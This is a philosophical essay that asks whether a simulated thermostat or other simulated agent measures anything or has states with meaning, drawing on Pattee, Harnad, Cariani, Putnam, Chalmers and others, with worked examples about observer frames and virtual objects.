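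The reply about rates assumes that only something that changes at its own pace can be measured. I think an engineer could satisfy that condition too easily. She could move the room program to a second computer with its own clock and connect it by cable to the computer that runs the thermostat. The simulated room would then go on cooling even if the thermostat stalled. The thermostat's computer would have to register a changing voltage on the cable, which looks like a measurement by Pattee's description. But the room would be just as imaginary as before. If "too cold" was not about a cold room when both programs ran on one computer, it is hard to believe that connecting a second computer would make it so.

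### What Harnad's reply leaves open

The objection is much weaker against Harnad, because he never argued from the fact that one equation covers both the device and its surroundings. He can say that in A, heat bends a strip of metal, and would do so even if nobody had ever called anything a temperature. In B, the simulated room contains no heat, just a number that is a temperature only under an interpretation.

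But B also contains physical causes. The computer stores the room number as a pattern of electric charge, and that pattern helps determine the pattern that stores the thermostat's state. This dependence is just as physical as the bending of the strip, and it doesn't rely on an interpreter either. Harnad accepts something like this when he says that the only "objects" in a symbolic description are the physical symbol tokens and their interactions. So the contrast between causation and interpretation isn't quite enough. He also needs the premise that a state can be about a property only through causal contact with something that has that property. A pattern of charge that stands for 18.9 degrees would be at 18.9 degrees itself only by coincidence.

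We can repair the argument with that premise. Nothing in B's simulated room has a temperature, so no temperature there can set the thermostat's state, and "too cold" is about temperature only by assignment. Thermostat A passes this test because the air does have a temperature, and C passes because of its thermometer. The repaired argument no longer implies that nobody measures anything. Its conclusion is also weaker, since it implies only that B's state is not about temperature, not that it is about nothing. Someone might still say that it is about the stored number, or about a virtual room that is real in some other way.

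The repair also works only for properties that a simulation lacks, such as the warmth of a room. If part of a farm simulation counts 22 records labelled "sheep" and stores the result, the program really does contain 22 of those records, whatever the label means. That part might therefore register a number, even though it has never had anything to do with a sheep.

Rocha and Joslyn describe a case of this kind as an effective example of emergent semantics in an artificial environment. It involves cellular automata, rows of simple cells that each switch on or off according to a rule about their neighbours. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best performers, to find rules that would solve a set task. In a well-known version, the row has to settle into all "on" if more than half its cells start on, and all "off" otherwise. The evolved rules produced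 moving boundaries between patterns, and these boundaries carried information along the row. Whether more than half the cells are on is a fact about the row itself, so Harnad's point about heat does not apply.

It is less clear that this is a measurement. The row both has the majority and registers it, so there is no device that is obviously separate from what it measures. Rocha and Joslyn regard selection as the step that ties a system's classifications to its environment, but in this experiment the researchers chose the task and set the standard for selection. Someone who thinks meaning must not depend on a programmer could reasonably object to that, even while accepting that the majority is really there.

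## What changes when an observer sees only part of the simulation?

An observer who can read both the room number and the thermostat's state in program B can always predict the next step. Suppose a visitor can see only a lamp that is on while the thermostat is in "too cold". From the same start as before, the lamp is on for three steps, off for three, on for three and off for two, and this eleven-step cycle repeats. In each cycle, the visitor counts four transitions from "too cold" to itself, two from "too cold" to "warm enough", three from "warm enough" to itself and two from "warm enough" to "too cold".

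By Cariani's transition test, this thermostat appears to measure something, because each of its states has two successors and the room number, which lies outside the thermostat, determines which one follows. But for the programmer, who can see the room number, every state of the program has only one successor, so the thermostat only computes.

The two observers have different observational frames. An observer's frame is the set of variables they can see and the length of history they keep. The argument that a full simulation contains only computation rests on the unexamined assumption that the observer has the programmer's frame.

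### A counter with four steps

A smaller program shows how the frame matters. A counter cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The simulated temperature is 0 when the counter is at 1 or 2, and 1 when it is at 3 or 4. At each step, the program sets the temperature and then the device copies it.

We can measure an observer's uncertainty about the next value in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability of one possible next value, given the information the observer already has. H is 0 if only one value is possible, and 1 if there are two possible values and they are equally likely.

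| What the observer has | What comes next | Uncertainty | Verdict of the transition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter and the copied value | One successor for every state | 0 bits | Computation |
| The present copied value | After 0, equally often 0 or 1; after 1, equally often 1 or 0 | 1 bit | Measurement |
| The present copied value and the one before it | After 0, 0 comes 1; after 0, 1 comes 1; after 1, 1 comes 0; after 1, 0 comes 0 | 0 bits | Computation |

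The program is the same in all three rows, so the verdict depends on what the observer can see and remember. An observer who sees only the copied value can become certain by either looking at the counter as well or remembering one more value.

The visitor needs a longer memory for thermostat B. When its lamp has been off for two steps, it stays off for a third step in one half of the pattern and comes back on in the other. She can tell the two halves apart only by remembering the last eight states. Without memory, her uncertainty averages about 0.94 bits per step.

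The stricter checks that exposed a random contact in thermostat A do not expose the copying device. Its value matches the simulated temperature every time, so anyone who knows the temperature at a given step also knows the copy's value. The programmer can also change the temperature herself, as the observer did with the hair dryer. If she replaces a 0 with a 1 just before the device copies it, the device shows 1. The device passes every check that a working thermometer would pass, although there is no heat anywhere in the simulated surroundings.

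### When would more information help?

In the counter program, a hidden variable makes the device look open to outside influence. Once the programmer displays the counter, the device no longer looks that way. The hidden variable could also be inside the device, like the concealed clock that imitated a thermometer, since an internal four-step counter would produce the same 0, 0, 1, 1. Cariani (1998) describes a related effect in organisms and robots. The more their behaviour depends on a long history, the more they seem to act independently of their surroundings. An outside observer then needs both their history and their current state to predict them.

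Short memory can have the same effect as a hidden variable, even when very little is left to learn. Suppose the temperature alternates between a thousand steps at 0 and a thousand steps at 1. An observer who remembers only the last value can predict no change and nearly always be right, and her uncertainty about the next value is only about 0.011 bits. Yet either value can still be followed by 0 or 1, so the test still counts the transitions as measurements. She would have to remember a thousand values to be certain of every step.

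An observer may also have all the variables, the full history and the program's code, and still be unable to predict the next step because she lacks the computing power to calculate it in time. Suppose the programmer replaces the counter with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number. The observer may not be able to calculate the values as fast as the program produces them. But if she restarts the program from the same starting number, she gets the same values again, because the information she already has determines them.

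If the programmer replaces the counter with a physical thermometer or a feed of live data, the program no longer has the form D′ = F(D), because its next state also depends on something it does not store. If the observer restarts it from the same state, the run may come out differently, for example because the air has warmed. She could not work out the next reading even with a display of all the program's variables or a faster computer. Of these four conditions, only input from outside the program means that the simulation is no longer closed. The other three limit only what someone knows about it.

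We could describe the program, the thermometer and the air together as one larger closed system, as the last section did with a physical room, but that would be a different system from the program alone. Whether a program's next state depends on anything beyond its own stored variables is a fact about that program, and it does not change with what an observer sees or remembers.

### New senses, or a newly visible variable?

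Cariani's claim that computers cannot produce new basic symbols does not apply when the observer cannot see some of the computer's states or processes. He makes this exception because he defines novelty in terms of an observer's model, an approach he calls "emergence relative to a model". He developed it in *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* and also credits Rosen.

Soler-Adillon explains in an article about games that an observer has to start by building a model. The observer cannot say that the system has done something new until she has defined its states and the transitions between them. When the model stops working, it matters how she has to repair it. Cariani (1997), in *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, distinguishes two cases. In combinatoric emergence, the system recombines elements that the model already includes, as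 a writer forms new strings from the letters of an alphabet. In creative emergence, the observer needs a new variable, which is like adding a letter to the alphabet. Each new independent variable adds one dimension to the model.

Suppose a greenhouse controller opens the vents when the air is warm. An observer can predict when the vents will open from the temperature alone until an engineer adds a humidity sensor to the controller. After that, the vents sometimes open on cool, damp mornings, so the observer has to add humidity to her model, which grows from one dimension to two.

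Now suppose the greenhouse is simulated. The program contains a humidity variable from the start, and an instruction for the controller to begin using it at step 1,000. An observer who sees only the temperature and the vents will have to add humidity to her model here too. The programmer's model already includes humidity, so she sees the program carry out an instruction she wrote. The same event is creative emergence relative to the observer's model and ordinary computation relative to the programmer's.

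Cariani can accept this result, since he says that novelty is in the eye of the observer. His account describes well when a scientist has to revise a model, but it is less useful for finding out what a device has gained. In the physical greenhouse, a new part connects the controller to the humidity of the air. In the simulated one, nothing has been added to the program, but an observer who cannot look inside either greenhouse has to make the same change to her model.

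### What can an observer infer about the hidden part?

Sisini, Sisini and Sisini (2023), in *Theoretical limits of Virtual Reality*, study this question with simple mechanical devices, which they call computers. A device's degrees of freedom are the independent variables needed to describe its state completely. A builder shows a device to an observer, and they agree on which of these variables she may see. The observer records the motion and looks for equations that account for it using only the visible variables.

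In one device, two disks slide around a dark box, but only one of them glows. The glowing disk travels in a straight line until it hits the other, and the observer sees only a sudden change of direction. She can't explain this without adding a hidden variable or an arbitrary constraint. In another device, a visible disk swings back and forth on springs while a hidden disk moves behind a partition. The hidden disk never affects the visible one, so the observer's equation for the swing works without it.

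Sisini and colleagues conclude that an observer will not notice hidden variables that do not interact with the visible ones. They also conclude that if the variables do interact, the observer will find no equations in the visible variables alone and will judge that the system is not a real physical one. They give examples but no general proof, and the second conclusion is too strong. The counter interacts with the copied value, yet an observer who remembers two values has an exact rule that does not include the counter.

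Physical systems can behave the same way. Suppose two weights hang on springs, a third spring joins them, and only one weight is visible. Ignoring friction, we can eliminate the hidden weight from the equations of motion. The displacement x of the visible weight then obeys x⁗ + px″ + qx = 0, where p and q are constants that depend on the weights and springs. An observer who uses this equation needs four starting values for the visible weight instead of the usual two. The extra values make up for not seeing the other weight, just as a longer memory does for the observer of the counter.

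A rule can describe the visible part of a simulation exactly without describing the mechanism that produces it. In *Virtualization of Classical Reality*, Sisini (2023) calls one system an "observable simulation" of another if, from given initial conditions, its visible coordinates follow the same path as the other system over a given period. Any further coordinates may be hidden or ignored. He proves that such a simulation exists for any system with a finite number of coordinates (at least two), if one of them changes continuously in a single direction throughout the period.

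Part of the proof is trivial, because an exact copy of a system reproduces its path, with or without unconnected machinery beside it. The more interesting part shows that a simpler mechanism can reproduce the same path. If one coordinate always increases, we can write all the others as functions of it and build a mechanism that enforces those functions. Sisini's example is a tellurion, a clockwork model of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Describing the two orbits takes three coordinates for the Earth and three for the Moon, but the tellurion's gears have only one degree of freedom.

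The theorem assumes that the observer only watches. If she could push the Moon, its orbit would change, while a push on the model Moon would turn the gears or break them. Sisini and colleagues give a similar example with a point of light on a rotating disk. The builder claims that the light is a particle held in orbit by a central force, and an observer who only watches its circular path has to agree. When she gets a rod to push the light with, she can stop it, and it doesn't fall towards the centre. The work on degrees of freedom therefore shows that an observer can conclude little from a path she has only watched, but it doesn't show that a simulation would fool someone who can interfere with it.

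Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, treats the world as a black box. An observer can send it signals and record its responses, but she can never look inside. She is part of the world, so physics limits her too. Recording one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an observer with finite energy can record only finitely many bits. Apart from hypotheses, she can only ever have a finite list of inputs and outputs. For simplicity, Fields assumes that the signals are free of noise and that her memory holds the entire list.

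He also assumes that we can place the epistemic cut between observer and world anywhere without changing how the whole behaves. He does not assume that an object has a state of its own, independent of its surroundings. From this classical starting point, he derives limits on what the observer can infer that resemble limits known from quantum theory. One result is that, even if the world does consist of separate objects, finite observations cannot single out any one of them. They identify only what he calls superpositions, roughly combinations of several candidates.

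The counter program shows how a finite record leaves several candidates for the hidden part. After a hundred rounds of 0, 0, 1, 1, that part may be a four-step counter or a much longer program that will do something different on step 401.

Unlike Fields's observer, B's programmer knows which variables belong to the thermostat, because she defined them. Fields distinguishes defining the parts of a model from identifying the parts of a system by observation, so his results do not prevent her from establishing that B's program is closed. They bear more directly on thermostat A, because nobody has a complete list of the variables in a physical room. They would also apply to an observer inside the simulation, if there could be one, who had to learn about the program from its effects.

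### What a program simulates, and for whom

So far the observers have differed in what they can see. They can also differ in what they take the program to represent. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, gives a formal account of this second difference. He proposes that a program simulates a system for an observer if the observer's causal model of the system is an abstraction of the program, meaning that it matches the program's behaviour once details have been left out. The observer supplies a mapping τ from states of the program to states of the system. In simplified notation, the condition is

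M_O = τ(M_L)

where M_O stands for the probabilities of the outcomes in the observer's model, and M_L for the probabilities of the program's outputs.

Simmons applies this to a language model asked to toss a coin. The observer maps the word "Heads" to a coin landing heads and "Tails" to it landing tails, and her model gives each outcome a probability of one half. A language model that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 is close enough if she tolerates small errors. But if the software always picks the more likely word, every toss comes up heads and the simulation fails.

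Applied to thermostat B, this definition implies that the program simulates a room for one user and a water tank for another, because each has a suitable mapping. That seems right, but the visitor's case is relative in a different way. Relabeling the room number as a water level does not change how many successors each state has, whereas hiding the number changes how many successors the visitor observes without changing any labels. Searle could accept that what a program simulates depends on its users, since that is what he means by assigned meaning, without accepting that covering a screen gives a thermostat semantics.

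How a coin lands depends on how someone throws it. Simmons says we call the result random because we toss the coin in a way that keeps us from distinguishing the throws that produce heads from those that produce tails. Similarly, the language model's answer depends on the user's request and on a random number the user cannot see, so the same request can produce different answers. But the hidden number does not connect the model to any coin.

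Simmons illustrates his definition without arguing for it. He cites disagreement among researchers about what language models can simulate as evidence that simulation is relative to an observer. This is weak support, because people also disagree about matters that do not depend on an observer. He also leaves interventions out of the coin example, so the definition compares only how often each outcome occurs in that case. A hidden machine that tossed coins and printed the results would also satisfy it.

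### Is meaning relative to a frame genuine?

Suppose the visitor and the programmer watch the counter program side by side. According to the transition test, the device measures in the visitor's frame and computes in the programmer's. If the visitor then looks at the programmer's screen and sees the counter, the device no longer measures in her frame, although nothing in the computer has changed.

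A realist about meaning, who thinks that what a state is about does not depend on anyone's point of view, will say that the test showed only that the visitor lacked information. Hiding a variable from the observer leaves the device unchanged. If it could give the device semantics, a programmer could ground the symbols of any program by hiding some of its variables from herself.

An operationalist, who defines concepts by the procedures for applying them, would reply that every description of what a device does is relative to a frame. Cariani holds a similar view, that we can draw clear boundaries between measuring, computing and acting only within a fixed observational frame. On this view the visitor and the programmer do not contradict each other. Similarly, a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and anyone can check both claims.

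This reply creates a problem for Cariani, though. In the discussion below *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, he says that a clear line between measurement and computation reveals "profound differences" between how digital computers and robots relate to their environments. If the line depends on the frame, those differences do too. An observer who sees only a few of a computer's variables could find the same transitions in the computer as in a robot.

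The comparison with the train is also imperfect because the programmer can work out exactly what the visitor will see, but the visitor cannot always work out what is on the programmer's screen. That seems a good reason to prefer the programmer's verdict. But if we always preferred the widest frame, we would have to say that thermostat A doesn't measure anything either, since we can also describe A and its surroundings as one closed system. The realist therefore needs a reason to use a narrow frame for A and a wide one for B.

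One reply to the realist is to appeal to the device's own limits instead of an observer's. The device in the counter program stores a single value. A stored 0 is sometimes followed by 0 and sometimes by 1, so no rule that uses only the stored value can determine the next one. This is true whether or not anyone is watching, because showing the counter to a person does not add it to the device. The realist therefore cannot dismiss the device's limited access as a fact about observers.

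Even so, changing the temperature is a better test of whether the device measures it than counting the successors of each state. Suppose the programmer lets the device store its last two values. It now passes through (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) in a fixed order, and each of these states has only one successor. By the transition test, the device stopped measuring when it gained a memory, although it still copies the temperature at every step. If someone changes the temperature, this device follows the change, while a device that runs on its own internal counter does not. This result doesn't depend on how much an observer remembers, or on whether anyone can predict the temperature.

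It depends on where the device ends. A programmer has labelled one variable "device" and another "temperature", but she could equally count both variables and the counter as a single device, and then nothing outside that device would set its state. Thermostat A has a similar problem in principle, since we can draw its boundary around the strip alone or around the strip and the air together.

Dependence under interference is also very common inside ordinary computations. When the clerk adds 17 and 5, the digit he writes in the tens column depends on what he carries from the units. If he changed the 5 to a 2, he would carry nothing and write 1 instead of 2. If we count the tens column as a device, it measures the units column. Almost every step of a calculation would then include a measurement, and we would lose Cariani's distinction between measurement and computation.

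A defender of simulated measurement could answer that thermostat B, unlike the tens column, also affects the number it responds to, by switching the simulated heater on and off. This feedback is a reason to treat the thermostat and the room as two interacting parts, whatever the programmer has called them. But a routine that finds a square root by repeatedly correcting a guess also has feedback, since the error determines each correction, which then changes the error. Few people would say that this routine senses and acts on a world of its own, so the defender still has to explain why the simulated room is a world for the thermostat if the guess is not a world for the routine.

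## Can a simulated agent's states be about its virtual world?

The simulated room and the guess in the square-root routine are both numbers stored in a physical computer, and the number for B's room physically affects the thermostat's state. One can therefore argue that B's thermostat measures and controls data in a computer. If B's room consists of those data, the thermostat's states could be about its own world just as thermostat A's are about ours.

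This is a stronger alternative to Pattee's and Harnad's views than the claim that a good enough simulation becomes the thing it simulates, because it doesn't require anything in B to be warm.

### Putnam's brain in a vat

The best-known source of the idea is a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined brains that have always lived in a vat, wired to a computer that sends them the signals that eyes and ears would normally send. The brains have experiences just like those of seeing trees, and a word "tree", but none has ever had contact with a tree. He also supposed that the arrangement came about by chance, so no designer who had seen trees could link the word to them indirectly.

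Putnam argued that when brains in a vat use the word "tree", they do not refer to trees. Resemblance is not enough for reference. If an ant crawling over sand accidentally traces a line that looks like Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill. A word needs the right kind of causal connection to its object. So if the brains' word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to whatever regularly causes their tree experiences. Putnam's candidates include the electronic impulses that reach the brains and the features of the program that produce those impulses.

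By the same reasoning, "too cold" in B may be about the stored number, since a number below 19 regularly causes that state, but it is not about temperature. Unlike the vat, B has a programmer, who has been in cold rooms and had them in mind when she chose the label. This links "too cold" indirectly to real cold, but she can remove the link by changing the label.

Another difference counts against B. The computer in Putnam's story sends signals along wires to a brain that is not part of the program, whereas B's thermostat is a few lines of the same program that computes the room. Applying Putnam's theory of reference to B first requires showing that the thermostat and its room are distinct enough for one to be about the other. In the same chapter, Putnam also considers a computer that converses well but has no sense organs. He concludes that its words refer to nothing, and remarks that two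 such machines could go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared.

### Virtual objects as digital objects

David Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, sets out Chalmers's main argument using the example of a cat that a child sees through a virtual reality headset. The virtual cat has effects, such as the child's experience of grey fur. But a digital object, roughly a data structure (an organized set of stored values), really causes that experience. So the virtual cat is that digital object. Beisbart notes that the argument assumes there is a virtual cat that can cause something, although Chalmers thinks the argument has some force even if there only seems to be one.

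Chalmers explains at least some virtual properties by their roles. A virtual shape does in the virtual world what a shape does in ours. If we treat temperature the same way, virtual temperature is whatever does in B what temperature does in a physical room. The room number plays that role in B, since it drifts towards the outdoor value, rises when the heater is on, and determines when the thermostat switches. On this view, "too cold" can represent a low virtual temperature, although it doesn't represent a low temperature.

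The repaired version of Harnad's argument requires causal contact with something that has the property in question. A virtual realist can accept that requirement, because the stored number has a virtual temperature and sets the thermostat's state.

But the same number also behaves like the water level in a draining tank, so its role in B doesn't make it a virtual temperature rather than a virtual depth. A richer simulation would narrow the choice, because few quantities other than temperature would also make virtual butter melt and virtual metal expand. But Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argues against Chalmers that virtual worlds always implement their source material selectively, and B implements very little of a room.

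Juul is responding to Chalmers's claim that a virtual calculator is a real calculator if it calculates. This is plausible for a calculator, but the equivalent claim about the heat in B is not. The safest version of the rival view is therefore that B's thermostat registers whether a stored number is low or high, without any mention of temperature. If registering a number in this way is enough for semantics, the conclusion that B has no semantics at all is false.

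### Would our own thermometers measure anything if we were simulated?

In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers also argues from our own situation. He maintains that we can't know we aren't living in a simulation, but that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true even if we were. He reasons that photons are whatever entities play the photon role. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities. Photons would still exist, and physicists would still be right about how they behave.

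The same argument applies to temperature as to photons. If we are simulated, some digital property makes mercury rise and water boil, and that property is what we have always called temperature. Our thermometers would then measure temperature itself, not a virtual counterpart. Chalmers compares such a world to Putnam's Twin Earth, where a different liquid fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. When the inhabitants say "water", they mean their own liquid and are not mistaken.

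The four-step argument implies that if a full simulation contains only computation, and we are in one, then nobody has ever measured anything. Our words would have no semantics either, including the word "simulation" in "we live in a simulation". Someone could accept this, since it follows only if we are simulated, but they would also have to accept that we can't know whether any thermometer has ever measured anything until we rule out that the universe is a computer program.

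Harnad, who denied that virtual beer is wet, would probably reject Chalmers's assumption that playing a role is enough. Chalmers replies to such doubts that science has already replaced our naive idea of colour and space as simple qualities with an account of what they do. He thinks that if we can accept that change, we should be able to accept digital photons.

Even if Chalmers is right about us, little follows about B. His argument assumes that the simulation has the same structure as the universe it simulates, but B's room has only the structure of one line of arithmetic. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, also points out that Chalmers assumes an idealized simulation that is perfect and permanent. And if we are simulated, "temperature" refers to a property of our own world, whatever that world consists of. B's room number is a number in a computer within that world, so our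 being simulated would not make it a temperature.

### Virtual fictions and physical hardware

McDonnell and Wildman (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, reject Chalmers's realism and treat virtual objects as parts of a game of make-believe, an idea they take from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In Walton's example, retold by Beisbart, some children agree that the tree stumps in a wood are bears. If there are thirty stumps, there are thirty bears in the game but only stumps in the wood. Walton calls the stumps props. In virtual reality, the images on a screen or the processes in a computer can serve as props, and we need not suppose that there are virtual cats as well.

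On this account B's room is cold only in the game. But the thermostat might still respond to the prop, which here is the stored numbers. Suppose one of the children is blindfolded, feels her way through the wood and shouts "bear!" whenever she touches a stump. In the game she is detecting bears, but she is actually detecting stumps, and would be even if the others had never agreed on a game. Similarly, B's thermostat would detect temperatures only in the game, but it would actually detect stored numbers. So fictionalism threatens the claim that the thermostat detects virtual temperature, but not the weaker claim that it detects stored numbers.

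Beisbart goes further and doubts that the hardware contains anything we could identify with a virtual object. An ordinary computer has only a few processors, and none of them is reserved for one simulated cat. Some aspects of the machine's state correspond to the cat, but he thinks calling an object an aspect of a state is a category mistake. The correspondence also depends on conventions about how to interpret the hardware. A data structure in the programmer's sense doesn't help either, because it is abstract and can't cause anything.

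In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), Chalmers replied to Beisbart and other critics that he means a physical data structure, "a realization of the abstract data structures" (quoted in *Constitution of Virtual Objects*). This seems a good answer for thermostat B. The machine may copy the room number around, but an engineer can find it at any moment and change it, as the programmer changed the temperature in the counter program, and the thermostat will respond. The thermostat can depend on the number in this way even if the number has no clear physical boundary.

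Beisbart also asks what else would be real if the cat is. The simulated galaxies that astronomers study would be, and perhaps so would "virtual roots" in a program that finds the root of a function. Programs often estimate an area by picking random points and counting how many fall inside it, and we could describe those points as pebbles thrown at the area. Beisbart finds it odd that virtual pebbles should exist only if the user thinks of the calculation that way, and just as odd that they should exist whenever someone could think of it that way. Someone who claims only that one stored value registers another can ignore the pebbles, but must still accept that the square-root routine registers its guess, as B's thermostat registers the room number.

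Olson raises a related problem about living organisms in computers. He asks what they are made of, where they are, and what prevents one of them from biting him. If the organism is a process in the hardware rather than an object, then sufficiently complex processes can be alive. An elephant's metabolism would then be alive as well as the elephant, giving us two living things where we thought there was one. Olson argues that even a living process would require a living material thing. In a computer, this would be his organism of metal and silicon, which could move only by taking over more of the hardware or giving some up, and would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped.

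A thermostat doesn't have to hold itself together as an organism does, so scattered charges could more easily be a thermostat than an animal. But Olson's question is still awkward for the rival view. In thermostat A the strip and the air are separate, whereas in B the same circuits subtract a tenth from the room number and compare the result with 19, so only the stored values are separate. If we say that the device is just the value "too cold", we make it very small, and if we include the circuits that apply its rule, we include the circuits that run the room.

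In discussing the view that simulated organisms inhabit a world of their own, Olson quotes Pattee's 1989 question about artificial life, "Why should we restrict it to non-symbolic environments?", though he notes that Pattee doesn't explicitly endorse the idea. Olson compares such worlds to Tolkien's. Nobody thinks that writing *The Hobbit* created a planet with goblins on it. A program describes its creatures in more detail than a novel does, but more detail doesn't make a description any more likely to be true of something. This is a good reason not to look for B's room in another universe, but it doesn't count against looking for it in the memory chip.

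### Does a computer compute when nobody is using it?

So far both sides have assumed that the computer is running a program. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) argue in *When does a physical system compute?* that this depends on more than the computer. Suppose six friends use a phone to split a restaurant bill of £50. Someone encodes the problem by pressing keys, the phone's circuits change state, and someone decodes the answer from the display. Horsman and colleagues hold that without the encoding and decoding there is no computation, "simply a physical system undergoing evolution".

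To simulate a system, someone must also describe it abstractly and fit that description into the computer's own abstract description before encoding it. The computer therefore simulates a model of a room, not the room itself. In this framework, the computer and the room interact only at the abstract level.

The user does not have to be a person, or even conscious. Horsman and colleagues say that an AI program could use a calculator, and that there is an objective fact about whether anything is encoding and decoding. They compare an unread computer to an Egyptian inscription when no one could read hieroglyphs any more. The inscription was only potentially a communication until someone deciphered the script.

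Suppose B runs and nobody ever looks at the results. According to Horsman and colleagues, it simulates nothing, but the room number still sets the thermostat's state at every step. Their account bears on whether B's number represents a temperature to anyone, but not on whether one part of the machine responds to another.

Chalmers thinks that a physical system implements a computation if it has the right causal structure, including what it would have done in other circumstances. This answers a worry Putnam raised in the 1980s, that even a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind if we label its states suitably. We could label a rock's successive states "too cold", "too cold", "too cold", "warm enough" and so on, to match a run of B. But we could not learn from the labels what the rock would have done from a different start. If we start B at 25 instead of 20, the first reading is 23.4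 and the thermostat stays in "warm enough". SelfAwarePatterns' *Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a blog summary of Chalmers's view, explains that the sequence had to have some necessity.

Horsman and colleagues also deny that such a rock computes, but their reason is that someone who chooses the labels after seeing the result can't use the rock to predict anything. The two accounts differ on the empty office, where Chalmers's conditions hold and theirs do not. His account fits the rival view better, because under it, whether one stored value depends on another is a fact about the machine. But it doesn't determine what the values stand for, since the programs for the room and the water tank have the same causal structure.

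In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues against the claim that running the right program could make a computer conscious. He agrees with Horsman and colleagues that computation is not intrinsic to a physical system, and calls it a "mapmaker-dependent description". Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and he argues that only an active, experiencing agent can divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. He distinguishes simulation, in which the physical carriers of the symbols cause the system's behavior, from instantiation, which depends on what a system is physically made of.

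Lerchner's requirement of an experiencing agent seems too strong when applied to the thin semantics of Pattee and Cariani. The strip in thermostat A also turns a continuous quantity into two states, open and closed, even when the house is empty. Cells were translating a four-letter genetic code long before any animal had experiences. Lerchner might answer that an open contact is not a meaningful state until somebody interprets it, but then his argument counts against thermostat A as much as against B.

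The published replies say little about this point. A preprint called *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds three conditions that a mapmaker must meet. *Computation Enables Action*, a forum post, rejects his conclusion about consciousness, arguing that nothing about biological brains is magical. Even if that is right, it does not settle what a simulated thermostat's states are about.

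### From one program to a physical thermometer

We can compare these views by moving B's room away from its thermostat in stages, while keeping the thermostat's rule the same. At the start, one program contains both the room and the thermostat. An engineer then splits it into two programs that run separately on the same machine, and the operating system passes the room number from one to the other. Next she moves the room program to a second computer and connects the two machines with a cable. Finally she replaces the second computer with a physical thermometer and connects the thermostat's output to a physical heater, which gives us thermostat C.

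Each view implies a different place for the first measurement:

| Criterion | First measurement | What is new there |
|---|---|---|
| One stored value depends on another, as virtual realism allows | One program | Nothing, since the dependence is there from the start |
| The thermostat's program needs input from outside itself | Two processes | The room number belongs to another program |
| A changing physical process sets a lasting symbol, as in Pattee | Two computers | A voltage on the cable changes at its own pace |
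| Something with a temperature sets the state, as in Harnad's repaired argument | Physical thermometer | The air has a temperature |
| The number originates in a physical state, as Horsman and colleagues suggest | Physical thermometer | Nobody encoded the starting value |
| An experiencing agent interprets the states, as in Lerchner | None of the four | A thermometer experiences nothing |

Drawing the line at two processes is hard to defend. The split does change the thermostat's program, which was part of a closed program and now waits for input. But the engineer could merge the two programs again without changing a single number or state. If the split gave "too cold" a meaning, she could add or remove that meaning by reorganizing her files.

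Putnam's vat also belongs at this stage, with a brain in place of the thermostat's computer. But the physical process that Pattee's criterion calls for is present even when the room and the thermostat are in one program. Ordinary computer memory holds each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to read the fading charge and restore it many times a second. That circuit turns a changing physical quantity into a stable symbol. The cable looks more important because we can see it, but neither the voltage on the cable nor the charge in memory is the temperature of a room.

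Replacing the second computer with a thermometer is the only step that changes what the state ultimately depends on. Before this step, the engineer could make the thermostat enter "too cold" by editing a stored number, but only afterwards can she do it by opening a window. It is therefore reasonable to say that the thermostat begins to measure temperature when the thermometer is added. This doesn't show that it measured nothing earlier. If its task had been to count records in a file, the thermometer would have made no difference to whether it could do so.

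Horsman and colleagues give another reason to draw the line in the same place. In their framework, a computation starts from an abstract value that someone encodes, such as the 20 that B's programmer typed in, while a scientific experiment starts from a physical system that someone wants to describe. The second computer is still part of a computation in this sense, because its first room number was also typed in. But an engineer who found the cable and didn't know what was at the other end would have to investigate the voltage experimentally. So their distinction depends partly on what the engineer knows and is trying to do.

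The virtual realist draws the line at the very beginning, which is the easiest position to state and the hardest to defend. If dependence is enough to make one state about another, then the clerk's tens column is about his units column, because the one depends on the other. The virtual realist could add that only some dependences count, such as those that help a device do its job, but then dependence alone would no longer be enough.

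Reversing the last step raises a problem for all the views based only on the present connection. Suppose thermostat C has controlled a physical room for a year, and then the engineer replaces the thermometer with the second computer. The air is at 22 degrees, the computer sends 18, and the thermostat enters "too cold". It seems to have made a mistake about the room. An identical thermostat that has only ever received numbers from that computer also enters "too cold", but it doesn't seem to have made a mistake, because the number it responds to is low. The two devices have the same rule, the same input and the same cable. If one is wrong and the other is not, what their states are about must depend on something else, perhaps on their history or on what they are for.

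## Are sensors and effectors necessary for meaning, and are they sufficient?

If a thermostat's history or purpose can determine whether it has made a mistake, then measurement and control may not be enough for meaning. They may not be necessary either. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several other accounts of what gives a state its content (what it is about). We can compare these accounts by applying each to the same simulated creature.

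The creature lives on a ring of 100 squares. Five of the squares, always at least seven apart, hold records labelled "food". Each square has a smell value, which is 10 minus the distance to the nearest food, or 0 if the food is more than 10 squares away. The creature loses one unit of energy with each step. Eating adds 20 units, and the food then reappears elsewhere. The program deletes a creature whose energy falls to 0. When a creature's energy reaches 100, the program copies it, with small random changes to its rule for responding to smells. The first creatures have random rules, and most of them starve. After many generations, nearly all the creatures enter a particular state when the smell is 7 or more, and then move towards the stronger smell. The programmer labels this state "food near" because the creatures enter it exactly when food is within three squares.

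For comparison, suppose an engineer has programmed a wheeled robot to drive to its charging dock whenever its sensor picks up the dock's infrared light.

### Could relations among symbols be enough?

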